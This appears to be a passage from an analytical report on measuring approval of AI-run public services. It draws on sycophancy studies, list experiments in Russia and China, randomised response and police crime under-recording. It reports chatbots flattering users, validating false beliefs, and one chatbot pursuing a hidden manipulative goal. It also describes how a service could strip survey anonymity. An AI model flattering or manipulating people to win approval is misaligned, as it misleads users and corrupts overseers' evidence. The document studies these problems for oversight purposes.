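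Ratings of another commercial chatbot show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, along with a separate set on which users had left feedback. An AI system flagged conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgment or script personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who leave ratings may not be typical, and some may want an adviser who takes over. Still, a developer who trained a model on those ratings without other safeguards would reward the kinds of conversation that were flagged.

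### How much models flatter, and how people rate it

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several habits, so their measurements differ. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated view on opinion questions 71.7% of the time, or 54.8% when instructed to put accuracy first. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to change its answers to factual questions, and its accuracy was 81.9% with that instruction and 59.6% without it.

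No single test can establish whether a model is sycophantic. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) asked four older models to judge a bet between the user and a friend on a point of fact. All four tended to favour whichever answer came last, and agreed with the user more when the user's answer came last. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Large sided with users in the ordinary setting but tended to side against them when a friend stood to lose.

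Experiments on approval mostly assign people at random to chatbots with different instructions. In the most realistic of Cheng and colleagues' three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. People who got the endorsing version rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and their likelihood of returning 0.61 points higher. Their belief that they had been right was also 1.03 points stronger, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower. Part of the gap in ratings may reflect people's dislike of being criticised by the other chatbot.

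*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Among 391 people who asked for personal advice, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its emotional support 0.54 standard deviations higher and its affirmation of them 0.73 higher, but rated its practical information about the same. When another 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly felt that it understood them, and were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say they had chosen theirs for useful advice.

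Politics shows a similar pattern. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, whose designs are described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026). In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o, one that validated their views or one that questioned them, or discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot. The second had 1,019 participants and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183, separated validation from facts. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them and considered those chatbots unbiased, but saw disagreeable ones as highly biased. Talking to an agreeable chatbot made their views more extreme and more certain. People enjoyed the conversation because of the validation,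 but it was the one-sided facts that hardened their views. A survey question about enjoyment would therefore miss the effect of those facts.

More flattery does not always win more approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, on matters such as investments and charitable giving. A chatbot instructed to flatter more got lower ratings for usefulness and enjoyment than the standard version. The standard version offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and improved accuracy on questions with a right answer by 0.12. Tests of 102 other models showed no increase in sycophancy over time.

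Naveed and Fain's two user studies, with about 200 people each, help reconcile these results. Participants found the accuracy-first chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the standard one, but extra flattery produced no significant gain. Approval may therefore peak near current models' level of agreement with users, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. If so, a service trained on ratings would gain little approval by becoming much more flattering, but would lose approval by becoming more candid.

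### When pleasing people is the job

A public service exists for its users, so much of the time it should do what pleases them. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a system that ignored ratings would miss real faults. Feeling understood also has value in itself. Someone who phones about a refused benefit deserves to be treated kindly as well as told the correct rule. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also show that a sycophantic adviser can still be useful.

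The objection fails when people approve of something because they don't know what happened. The traveller with no ticket wanted one, and gave a good rating because they believed they had it. An overseer therefore needs to separate earned approval from induced approval. Earned approval comes from what the service did for people, while induced approval comes from influence on their judgment that they would reject if they understood it. Approval won by honestly explaining a delay is earned, because most people would welcome the explanation.

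Carroll and colleagues list four features found in definitions of manipulation: an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. Intent is the hardest to establish in an AI system, but an overseer doesn't need to establish it. Someone who misses an appeal deadline because of bad advice loses the same amount of money whether or not the system intended it.

### Later regret

One test is to ask people again after they have seen the consequences. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many soon regretted it, in words such as "it wasn't me".

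The same research shows how the test can fail. In another group of about 50 cases, people had adopted false beliefs that Claude had validated, and most who acted on them expressed no regret. The appeal of flattery doesn't necessarily wear off, either. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either used one of three chatbots regularly or used none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one did, although they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

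Regret is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a lack of regret is weak evidence that there isn't one. A caller who never learns about an unclaimed payment won't regret missing it. Callers may also regret following good advice if it turns out badly.

### Objective outcomes

Another test compares approval with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as payment records. Let *g* be the share of callers who were paid correctly, *a* the approval rate among them and *b* the approval rate among the rest:

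overall approval = *ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*

Suppose the helpline pays 80% of callers correctly, and that 70% of those callers and 30% of the others approve of the service. Overall approval is 62%. After an update, the helpline still pays 80% of callers correctly, but the approval rates rise to 72% and 60%, which raises overall approval by 7.6 points to 69.6%. Six of those points come from callers who didn't get what they were owed.

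This pattern should prompt an investigation, though it doesn't prove manipulation. The update might have made the system more polite, or better at explaining decisions. Naveed and Fain's writing study is similarly ambiguous. The accuracy-first chatbot was less popular, but the emails people wrote with its help were not significantly better or worse than the others. An AI model graded the emails, and with about 50 people per chatbot, the study could have missed a modest difference. Some benefits, such as reassurance, also have no objective measure.

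### Whether people would accept the influence

The remaining test is to tell people how the system influenced them and see whether they still approve. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation and explained what the chatbot was trying to achieve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards that goal, and they rated the chatbot as less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned.

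The explanation has to be specific. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a flattering reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but the reply influenced them just as much. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots for sycophancy easily distinguished very sycophantic ones from the rest, with a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. So people can notice flattery when asked about it, but a general satisfaction question may not remind them of it.

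A warning can also lower the ratings of an honest system. Everyone in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results don't show how much a warning would have lowered approval of an honest one. To find out, an overseer could describe the helpline's methods to a random half of callers before they rate it, and do the same for a version without the suspected influence. If the description lowers approval much more for the first version, much of that version's approval probably came from the influence.

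Even this comparison relies on the judgment of people who have already talked to the system. Someone who has come to depend on it may learn exactly how that happened and not mind. The definition in REALab uses people's preferences before any manipulation, which suggests asking people before their first call what kinds of influence they would accept. But their later answers may be better, because people's views also change for good reasons, such as learning how the benefit rules work. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the system, which requires a comparison group that doesn't use it.

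## Approval polls where an honest answer may be risky

Asking people again later, or explaining how a system influenced them, works only if they then say what they think. Someone whose disability benefit or building permit depends on an AI system may decide that a complaint isn't worth the risk. Others may have to answer, for instance if they can't submit a claim until they have rated the system.

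Compelled-response bias is the distortion that occurs when people cannot decline to answer a survey, or believe that an honest answer could harm them. The term isn't standard in survey research, which treats these as two problems. They need different remedies, because making a survey voluntary lets reluctant people leave but doesn't reassure frightened people who stay. Guaranteeing anonymity may reassure them, but it won't stop reluctant people from ticking any box just to reach the next page.

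Preference falsification is the established term for hiding one's opinions out of fear, as when people in autocracies hide their political opinions because of the threat of repression. Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, credit the term to Timur Kuran, who used it to explain the rapid decline of the Soviet Union. They treat it as another name for social desirability bias, but the motives can differ. Someone who is polite to a computer avoids a moment's awkwardness, while a claimant who praises the system that decides their claim may be trying to protect their income. That motive lasts as long as the system has power over the claimant, even if someone else runs the survey.

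### When the law requires an answer

In 2010 Canada's Conservative government cancelled the mandatory long-form census questionnaire, which went to one household in five, and in 2011 it ran a voluntary National Household Survey instead. A new Liberal government restored the mandatory form in 2015, in time for the next census (CJME, 2026). The voluntary survey's questions were nearly identical to the old ones, so comparing the two is close to an experiment on the effect of making a survey mandatory.

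According to Statistics Canada's *Guide to the Census of Population, 2016*, 93.8% of households that received the long form in 2006 completed it. The rate fell to 68.6% when the survey was voluntary and rose to 96.7% when it became mandatory again. It was about 97% in 2021 (paNOW, *Online response rate to census questionnaire hits new high, Statistics Canada says*, 2021). For 2026, Statistics Canada (2026) reports 98.4% for the whole census, including the short form.

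Statistics Canada's *National Household Survey* also gives a weighted response rate of 77.2% for 2011. The two rates differ because, after a fixed date, the agency pursued only a subsample of the households that had not replied, and gave those households more weight so that they also represented the rest. An overseer with a small budget could do the same. Even at the weighted rate, the worst-case bounds for a yes-or-no question were about 23 points apart in 2011, compared with 3 points in 2016.

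Statistics Canada expected fewer replies to its voluntary 2011 survey, so it sent the survey to one household in three. Canada's chief statistician said that more people responded in 2011 than in 2006, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. The larger sample made up for the lost precision but not for nonresponse bias. The chief statistician thought the agency had largely offset that bias in other ways but would never remove it completely.

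The damage was greatest in small places. Statistics Canada does not publish results for an area where nonresponse reaches 50%, because its studies found too much bias beyond that point. Its *Data dissemination for NHS standard products* shows that 3,439 of 4,567 municipalities met this standard. The other 1,128 contained only 3.4% of the population the survey covered, so the national figures could look sound even though a quarter of municipalities had no published results. The IRS chatbot survey, with an expected response rate of 2.6%, would not have met the standard.

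Nield and Nordstrom (2016), in *Response Bias in Voluntary Surveys*, compared the people in the 2011 sample with those in three earlier censuses and concluded that the voluntary survey under-represented young people and high earners. Some of their evidence is hard to interpret. For example, the married share of adults rose from 48% in 2006 to 59% in 2011, which may partly reflect a change in how the data files classify unmarried couples.

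Weighting can correct an imbalance in age because the short census form remained mandatory and recorded everyone's age, but no such record exists for opinions. Nield and Nordstrom cite a review of 59 studies, which found that nonresponse bias is more likely for questions about attitudes than about behaviour. This seems to be a reason to make satisfaction surveys compulsory as well.

### When a form requires an opinion

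Compulsion suits the census because most of its questions are about facts, such as birthplace, rent and the number of bedrooms. A reluctant person can answer them correctly with little effort, and the agency can compare the totals with other records. But in an approval poll, nobody can check whether a person who ticks "satisfied" means it. Nield and Nordstrom also mention the economist Michael Veall's argument that a voluntary survey may contain fewer false answers, because people who would lie if compelled can choose not to respond. On that view, making a survey compulsory partly replaces nonresponse bias with measurement error.

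Researchers have tested a milder kind of compulsion, online questionnaires that won't continue until the person answers. Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, found that requiring an answer to every question made more people drop out and lowered the quality of the answers. They examined problems such as faked and random answers. Sischka (2016), in *Consequences of the forced answering option*, reports only small direct effects, and some evidence that forced answering works through reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that has been taken away. The evidence for reactance is weak because the researchers measured it only after some people had dropped out, and those people may have resented the rule most.

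These results justify caution about required ratings, but the size of the harm is uncertain because people in the experiments could close the page. A claimant who has to rate the helpline before submitting a claim can't leave without losing the claim, so someone who would have dropped out of an ordinary survey may just click any answer.

Suppose 55% of claimants are satisfied, and 20% of all claimants, whatever their opinion, click the first option to get past the question. If that option is "satisfied", the measured satisfaction rate is 0.8 × 55% + 20%, or 64%. If it is "dissatisfied", the measured rate is 44%. The response rate is 100% in both cases, so an overseer who judged surveys by their response rates would rank this survey first.

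Requiring answers also makes fear distort the results more. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) estimates that about 10% of Chinese citizens don't feel comfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys. They answer "don't know" or give no answer, and older, poorer, less educated and rural people are more likely to do so. A form without those options would push some of them into stating support they don't feel, and the results wouldn't reveal it. If the form allows those responses, an overseer can at least count them.

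### Hiding an opinion in a count

A list experiment lets people express a risky opinion without stating it. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless items, and the other sees the same list plus the sensitive item. Everyone reports how many items apply to them, but not which ones. Because chance alone decides who sees the longer list, any difference between the average counts should come from the extra item:

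estimated share = (mean count in the group shown the sensitive item) − (mean count in the group not shown it)

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), when Vladimir Putin's approval was above 85%. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, surveyed about 1,600 people in each of two waves. In one experiment, people saw the names of three party leaders and reported how many they generally supported. A randomly chosen group also saw Putin's name. In January the average count was 1.11 without Putin and 1.92 with him, and the difference of 0.81 gave an estimate of 81% support. When Levada asked directly, 86% said they supported him. The gap between the two figures was small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that most of the support was sincere.

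The method fails to hide a person's view of Putin if they see all four names and answer "four" or "none". Answering "four" reveals support, which is harmless, but answering "none" reveals opposition. Someone who dislikes all four politicians therefore has a reason to answer "one" instead, which would make Putin look more popular. Because many Russian politicians are unpopular, the researchers checked for this effect and found little sign that it had much influence on the results.

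The method is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the January estimate ran from 70% to 91%, compared with 85% to 88% for the direct question. The interval is wider because the counts also vary with people's opinions of politicians other than Putin.

### When a longer list lowers the count

The same researchers repeated the work from 2020 to 2022, again with about 1,600 people in each wave, and reported much larger gaps than before (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*).

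| Survey | Support for Putin, asked directly | Support for Putin, list experiments |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 86% | 79% and 81% |
| March 2015 | 88% | 79% and 80% |
| November 2020 | 63% | 50% and 54% |
| February 2021 | 63% | 40% |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40% and 44% |
| June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% |
| June 2022 | 84% | 55% and 63% |

The researchers also ran placebo experiments, which applied the method to people whom Russians could safely like or dislike, and these produced large gaps too. In March 2021, 56% said they supported the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro when asked directly, compared with 34% in the list experiment. In June, the figures for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who died in 1982, were 61% and 39%. The Putin result therefore may not mean that about 20% of Russians had become too afraid to admit opposing him, even though Russia had grown more repressive and its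 security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020.

Few Russians were probably afraid to admit disliking Castro. The likelier explanation is artificial deflation, in which people undercount the items on a list, especially when it is long, perhaps because they skim or lose track. Adding the sensitive item makes the list longer, so the estimated share of people who choose it comes out too low, and the result looks the same as if people had been afraid to answer honestly.

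If deflation were the same for everyone, the gap for Castro, the placebo, would show how much to subtract from the gap for Putin. In June 2022 the gap between direct and list estimates was 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro, leaving 7 points that fear might explain. When the researchers used lists of statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", instead of politicians, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, leaving nothing for fear to explain. Each of these differences has a margin of error of more than 10 points, so the data are consistent with either no falsification or a good deal of it.

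Deflation may also vary from one politician to another. Careless answers could pull every estimate towards 50%, which would affect a very popular leader more than Castro. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate, fell from 30% to 18%, further from 50%. For Navalny, the list estimates were close to the roughly 20% who expressed support directly. If the lists lowered his figure too, more Russians supported him than would admit it.

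Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't be sure. This seems the most reasonable interpretation, because otherwise Russians would have to have been nearly as afraid of criticising Castro as of criticising Putin. When Levada asked Russians directly in 2024, 85% to 87% still said they approved of Putin, according to IStories (2024).

The trend is more dependable than the level, as long as deflation stays about the same. Between June 2021 and June 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, direct support rose by 15 points, and the list estimate rose from under 50% to 63%. An overseer could use list experiments to follow changes in satisfaction with a service, but would have to keep the lists and the way of asking the same, which may be difficult. Levada switched from paper to tablets between 2015 and 2020, and nobody knows whether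 the switch contributed to the larger gaps.

List experiments also don't correct for people who refuse to talk to a pollster. Cooperation rates in the later Russian surveys were between 43% and 54%. If frightened people mostly refused, both the direct and the list estimates were too high.

### The Communist Party of China

Carter and colleagues ran two online surveys in China in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. They asked about the country's leadership directly and then through list experiments.

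| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | Agreed in list experiments |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65% to 70% |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90% to 94% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is the best I can think of | 85% to 89% | just over 50% |

They conclude that people conceal opposition because they fear repression. The average overstatement of support is 28.5 points in their introduction and 25.5 in their conclusion. Both figures are about twice the 14-point average from a review of 21 studies of authoritarian regimes.

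But the placebo gaps in Russia were between 12 and 31 points in the same years, and the main text of the Chinese study reports no placebo experiment. Artificial deflation could therefore account for much or even all of the difference in the table. The deflation may have been weaker in China because people answered online. Frye and colleagues mention an online experiment in Russia in which the list overstated Putin's popularity.

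Another result is harder to explain by deflation. When asked directly, 64% said they would not protest against the government, and 8% of those gave fear of the consequences as the reason, or about 5% of everyone surveyed. In the list experiment, nearly 40% agreed that fear would keep them from protesting, and undercounting would have lowered this figure. But part of the increase may come from the format. The direct question made people choose between fear and support for government policies, while someone who felt both could agree with the statement about fear in the list.

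Careless answers could in principle produce both results. Someone who picks a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, a difference of 0.5. If a fraction *e* of respondents answer this way and the rest answer truthfully:

list estimate = (1 − *e*) × true share + *e* × 0.5

For carelessness alone to lower Xi's support from 94% to 67%, about 61% of people would have had to answer at random. For it to raise the share who feared protesting from 5% to 40%, 78% would have had to do so. That is hard to believe, especially since the researchers dropped the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents and got similar results when they excluded inattentive people. At least some of the fear is probably real.

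Other studies in China disagree about how much direct questions overstate support. *Making the List*, by Nicholson and Huang, describes an earlier list experiment in face-to-face interviews that found only 4 points more distrust than direct questions did. Carter and colleagues object that some of its harmless items were easy to verify, such as attending a sports match once a week, which made the count less anonymous. They also note that people in face-to-face interviews sometimes count the items on their fingers, in view of the interviewer. Truex thinks surveys almost certainly exaggerate support for the Party, but that the Party still has broad support. Truex also thinks no study has yet combined a good national sample with a valid method for sensitive questions.

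Fear can also reverse a comparison between groups. When Carter and colleagues asked directly, members of China's ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, minority support was about 20 points lower than Han support. Deflation can't explain the reversal if it affects both groups equally. If the people most dependent on a benefit also report being the most satisfied with it, an overseer should consider whether fear has reversed that comparison too.

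### Letting a die give some of the answers

Randomised response protects people in a different way, by making some of the answers meaningless. Suppose an overseer asks permit applicants whether they are satisfied with the AI system that decides their applications. Each applicant privately rolls a die and must answer "no" on a 1, "yes" on a 6, and truthfully on any other number. A "no" may then come from a dissatisfied applicant or from someone who rolled a 1.

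One sixth of people say "yes" because of the die, and four sixths give their real opinion. If *p* is the share who are truly satisfied:

share who say yes = 1/6 + (4/6)*p*

If 60% say yes, true satisfaction is *p* = (0.60 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 0.65, or 65%, although nobody knows which individuals are satisfied.

Dividing by 4/6 also multiplies the sampling error by 1.5. With 1,000 people, the 95% margin of error is 1.5 × 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question.

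The protection is only partial. A dissatisfied person says "no" five times out of six, and a satisfied person only once out of six, so a "no" makes the odds that someone is dissatisfied five times higher. If 35% of all applicants are dissatisfied, 73% of those who say "no" are. Forcing more of the answers protects people better but makes the estimate less precise. The table shows how many people an overseer would need to ask for a margin of error of 3 points if 65% are satisfied. The list experiment figure is based on a standard deviation of 1 for the counts, which roughly fits the Russian results.

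| Method | People needed | What one answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 970 | The person's stated opinion |
| Die, with 1 for "no" and 6 for "yes" | 2,300 | A "no" raises the chance of dissatisfaction from 35% to 73% |
| Die, with 1 or 2 for "no" and 5 or 6 for "yes" | 9,500 | A "no" raises it from 35% to 52% |
| List of three harmless items plus the sensitive one | 17,000 | Usually little, but a count of 0 or 4 gives the opinion away |

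The die method also works only if people follow its rules. A satisfied applicant who rolls a 1 has to say "no" to a question about the system that will decide their permit, and may be afraid to. If one in four of the people who should say "no" said "yes" instead, the share of yes answers would rise from 60% to 70%, and estimated satisfaction would rise from the true 65% to 80%.

### When the AI decides the claim

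Permit applicants don't risk prison for an honest answer, so the Russian and Chinese results can't show how many applicants would hide their dissatisfaction. But applicants are more exposed in one way, because the system that decides their application may also hold their file and a record of every conversation with them, which makes both methods easy to defeat.

If the service's own app rolls the die, the service can identify who rolled a 3 and was therefore asked to answer honestly, so a "no" from that person is an open complaint. Rolling a real die at home avoids this. A private fact, such as the month of a relative's birthday, could replace the die, but only if the service has no record of it. Many benefit agencies hold the birth dates of whole families.

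A list experiment fails in a similar way if the system can check the harmless items. Suppose the items are having moved house recently, having a child at school and owning a car. If an applicant's file shows that two of these are true, and the applicant reports two on the longer list, which adds being satisfied with the service, the system can infer that the applicant is not satisfied. Items such as "I enjoy cooking" are safer. The service also shouldn't control who sees which list. If it showed the longer list to people likely to agree with an average of 0.1 more harmless items, measured satisfaction would rise by 10 percentage points.

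Linking answers to accounts removes even more of the protection. If the tone of earlier calls has already led the system to estimate a 70% chance that an applicant is dissatisfied, one "no" in the first die method raises it to 92%. Surveying the same people every month, with a new roll each time, makes this worse. A dissatisfied person would say "no" in about 10 months out of 12 and a satisfied person in about 2, so a year of linked answers would reveal nearly everyone's true opinion. An overseer could avoid this by sampling different people each month.

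A system that does none of these things can still get false answers if people believe it does. Truex describes how Chinese respondents open a link on their phones and never find out whether the government can see what they write. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020), by Shen and Truex, mentions experiments in which people in China did not give more politically correct answers when told a survey was affiliated with the Communist Party. Perhaps they weren't afraid, or they assumed the Party could see every survey anyway. The same ambiguity affects the experiments on politeness towards computers, where people may have thought the machine next door was connected to the first.

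Anonymity is credible only if an independent body holds everything needed to identify a critic. It needs its own copy of the list of applicants so that it can choose and contact people without telling the service whom it chose. It must also control the random assignment, the individual answers and any key that links these to names, and use its own phone numbers and web servers. If the survey ran inside the service's app, the service could see the answers first, whatever the privacy notice promised.

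The body also has to control what it releases. Even an unsigned comment about a claim delayed since a particular hospital stay could identify its author to a system that has the file. Totals can also identify people in small groups, which is one reason Statistics Canada doesn't publish survey results for places with fewer than 40 people. The body needs a legal right to refuse if the service, its supplier or the minister responsible asks for individual answers, because applicants have little reason to trust a promise that any of them could overrule.

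Deleting the key as soon as the survey ends would prevent anyone from leaking it or demanding it later. But if the body kept it for a year, it could compare later decisions on critics' applications with those on similar applications from satisfied people to find out whether the fear was justified.

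## Police-recorded crime in England and Wales

Police forces in England and Wales recorded the crimes that people reported to them, and for years ministers and senior officers judged the forces by whether the total fell. This gave the forces much the same conflict of interest as a helpline that surveys its own callers.

Since 1981 a household survey, now called the Crime Survey for England and Wales, has provided a second count by asking people which crimes they have suffered. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) commissions it, and the police have no part in choosing whom to interview. The gap between the two counts eventually helped to discredit the police figures, but officials had known about it for years by then.

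### From a phone call to a crime record

*Crime-recording* (2014), by the police inspectorate HMIC (Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary), traces what happened to a report of a crime. Most reports came by phone. A call handler opened an incident report and gave it a code, such as burglary, but in most forces this was not yet a crime record. An officer usually visited first and decided whether to create one, and the rules of the Home Office, the interior ministry, allowed up to 72 hours for this.

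Under a standard introduced in 2002, police must record a crime, even without proof, if the victim's account probably amounts to one and no credible evidence contradicts it. Police still failed to record many reports as crimes. One woman heard someone scraping at her patio door lock at night and then running away, and the officers told her it was only a suspicious act. A 90-year-old whose front door was broken reported a stolen handbag, but the officer thought she was "a bit confused" and recorded nothing.

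Police could also record a crime and then downgrade it. In one case an attacker punched a young woman and took her trainers and house keys. The first officer recorded a robbery, but a later one changed it to an assault, reasoning that the trainers had fallen off. Lastly, a force could cancel the record, which police called "no-criming". The rules permit this when verifiable information shows that no crime happened, for instance when someone finds their "stolen" car where they had parked it. A force may not cancel a record just because its investigation found no proof either way.

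### Targets and the evidence to Parliament

James Patrick, a constable in London's Metropolitan Police who had worked as an analyst, took his concerns to his MP, Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the Commons Public Administration Committee. The committee opened an inquiry. In its *Oral evidence* (2013), Patrick describes robberies recorded as "theft-snatch", a category the Home Office did not recognise. Some internal reports on one London borough showed street robberies up 400%. A couple of days later, the same reports showed no increase in robbery but a large increase in theft-snatch.

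Rodger Patrick, a retired chief inspector, told the MPs about "cuffing", or keeping reported crimes out of the figures. The term comes from the magician's trick of making things vanish up a sleeve. Officers might disbelieve the victim, log stolen goods as lost property, or count break-ins to five or six cars on a street as one crime.

The Home Secretary abolished national targets in 2010, but local ones remained. London's mayor wanted a 20% reduction in crime. Peter Barron, a retired detective chief superintendent, said that the mayor's office thought it was asking for 20% fewer victims, but senior officers took it as an instruction to record 20% fewer crimes. No witness described a written order to falsify anything. The pressure passed down through daily meetings, appraisals and promotions, as one would expect from Campbell's law.

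The committee found this persuasive. UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014) summarises the committee's conclusion that targets create "perverse incentives to mis-record crime". The inspectorate was more cautious. It wrote to 20 witnesses who seemed to have direct evidence of pressure to mis-record, and none of those who replied could substantiate it. In its online survey, about a fifth of the officers and staff who made recording decisions reported recent pressure not to record a crime, but respondents had chosen to take part. Its inspectors did find an email in which an assistant chief constable, worried about high burglary and robbery figures, told staff to investigate reports before recording them.

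Deliberate manipulation is hard to prove from files because a dishonest officer and a badly trained one leave the same gap in the records, but an overseer can still measure that gap.

### Two counts that drifted apart

The survey asks victims whether they told the police. Statisticians can therefore compare the two counts for types of crime that both cover:

recording ratio = crimes recorded by police / crimes that survey victims say they reported

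The ratio would be 1 if police recorded every crime reported to them. In 2013–14 it was 0.81. Of every 100 comparable crimes, victims reported about 43 to the police, who recorded about 35. The ratio measures only the loss between reporting and recording, for which the police are responsible.

| Period | Recording ratio | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 to late 1990s | 50–62% | |
| Mid-2000s | about 90% | New recording standard in 2002, outside audits from 2003 |
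| 2011–12 and 2012–13 | 71% | Regular outside audits had ended in 2007 |
| 2013–14 | 81% | Growing public scrutiny |

The timing suggests that audits mattered but doesn't prove it, because the new standard and the first audits were introduced at almost the same time. HMIC thinks the end of the audits probably contributed to the decline, and the ONS suspects that forces gradually stopped following the standard.

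Between 2007–08 and 2012–13, police-recorded crime fell by 32%, while crime measured by the survey fell by only 19%. Because crime really was falling, the exaggeration in the police figures was easy to miss. A similar error in a self-run satisfaction survey could go unnoticed while the service was improving.

The ratio is itself imperfect because its police count includes crimes against businesses and children under 16, and the main survey interviews neither. These crimes raise the ratio, so the real shortfall may have been larger than it appeared. The survey also covers only people living in households, and even 35,000 households a year are too few to give reliable results for each of the 43 forces. It could show that crimes were missing nationally, but not which forces or decisions were responsible.

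### The loss of the National Statistics label

In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, the body that oversees official statistics, withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from police-recorded crime. Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014) reports that the Authority cited "accumulating evidence" that the data might be unreliable. The Crime Survey kept the mark. The police figures were still published, but the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales, Year Ending December 2013* (2014) opens by stating that they had failed to meet the required standard.

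The UK Statistics Authority's warning came late. Its chair, Andrew Dilnot, told the Public Administration Select Committee that official reports had raised concerns about the lack of audits about three years earlier. The ONS had published a paper on the growing gap between the survey and the police figures in January 2013. The authority acted after police officers had testified in public. The committee credited its own inquiry for the decision and called the authority, the ONS and the Home Office "far too passive". An independent survey can provide evidence of a problem for years without anyone being required to respond.

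The sanction was also awkward because it applied to figures published by the ONS, which accepted the numbers as police forces supplied them. Pullinger (2015), the head of the government's statistical service, notes in the letter *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* that the authority had set the ONS 16 requirements for regaining the label. To meet them, the ONS had to work through the Home Office, the inspectorate and the police. No force lost money or powers when the label was withdrawn, but the withdrawal made the doubt about the figures official and visible to everyone who read them.

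### How the inspectorate measured the missing crimes

HMIC examined all 43 forces between February and August 2014. It chose records from the year to 31 October 2013, before it had announced the inspection, so that forces could not improve their behaviour in preparation.

HMIC's most useful decision was to sample incidents by their opening code, which was entered when the call came in, before the police had exercised most of their discretion. Each incident also had a closing code, entered after the police had dealt with it. A sample of incidents closed as crimes would have missed a burglary that officers had closed as a "suspicious incident". Auditors read the records, listened to the calls and decided whether the rules required a crime record. Forces could dispute the findings, but the inspectorate made the final decision.

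The auditors identified 6,880 crimes that police should have recorded through the two main routes. Police had recorded 5,705 of them, or 83%. But HMIC had included extra robberies and sexual offences, because each made up only about 2% of recorded crime and a proportional sample would have contained too few. Weighting the results to match the national mix of crimes gave a recording rate of 81%, plus or minus 2 points. About one reported crime in five, or more than 800,000 a year, went unrecorded.

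The rate was 89% for burglary, 86% for criminal damage, 74% for sexual offences and 67% for violence. James Patrick had estimated that the Metropolitan Police under-recorded rape and serious sexual offences by 22% to 25%, close to the national shortfall of 26% for sexual offences. His claim that about 80% of cancelled sexual offence reports were wrongly cancelled is further from the national findings. HMIC judged 220 of 1,077 rape cancellations across the country (20%) to be wrong, although his figure came from a different set of files in one force.

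Cancelling and downgrading explain little of the missing total, although they featured heavily in the testimony. Police cancelled 3.1% of recorded crimes. If a fifth of those decisions were wrong, as in the violence, robbery and rape cases that HMIC checked, cancellation wrongly removed about 0.6% of recorded crime. Auditors found 96% of records correctly classified. Most of the missing crimes had never been recorded, so an auditor who started from the crime database would have found relatively few errors.

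HMIC attributed about half of the failures to poor supervision and 21% to ignorance of the rules. In over a quarter, the police or the victim had lost touch or given up, or the police had wrongly disbelieved the victim. These categories don't cover motives, so "poor supervision" could easily include cases where a supervisor was under pressure to meet a target.

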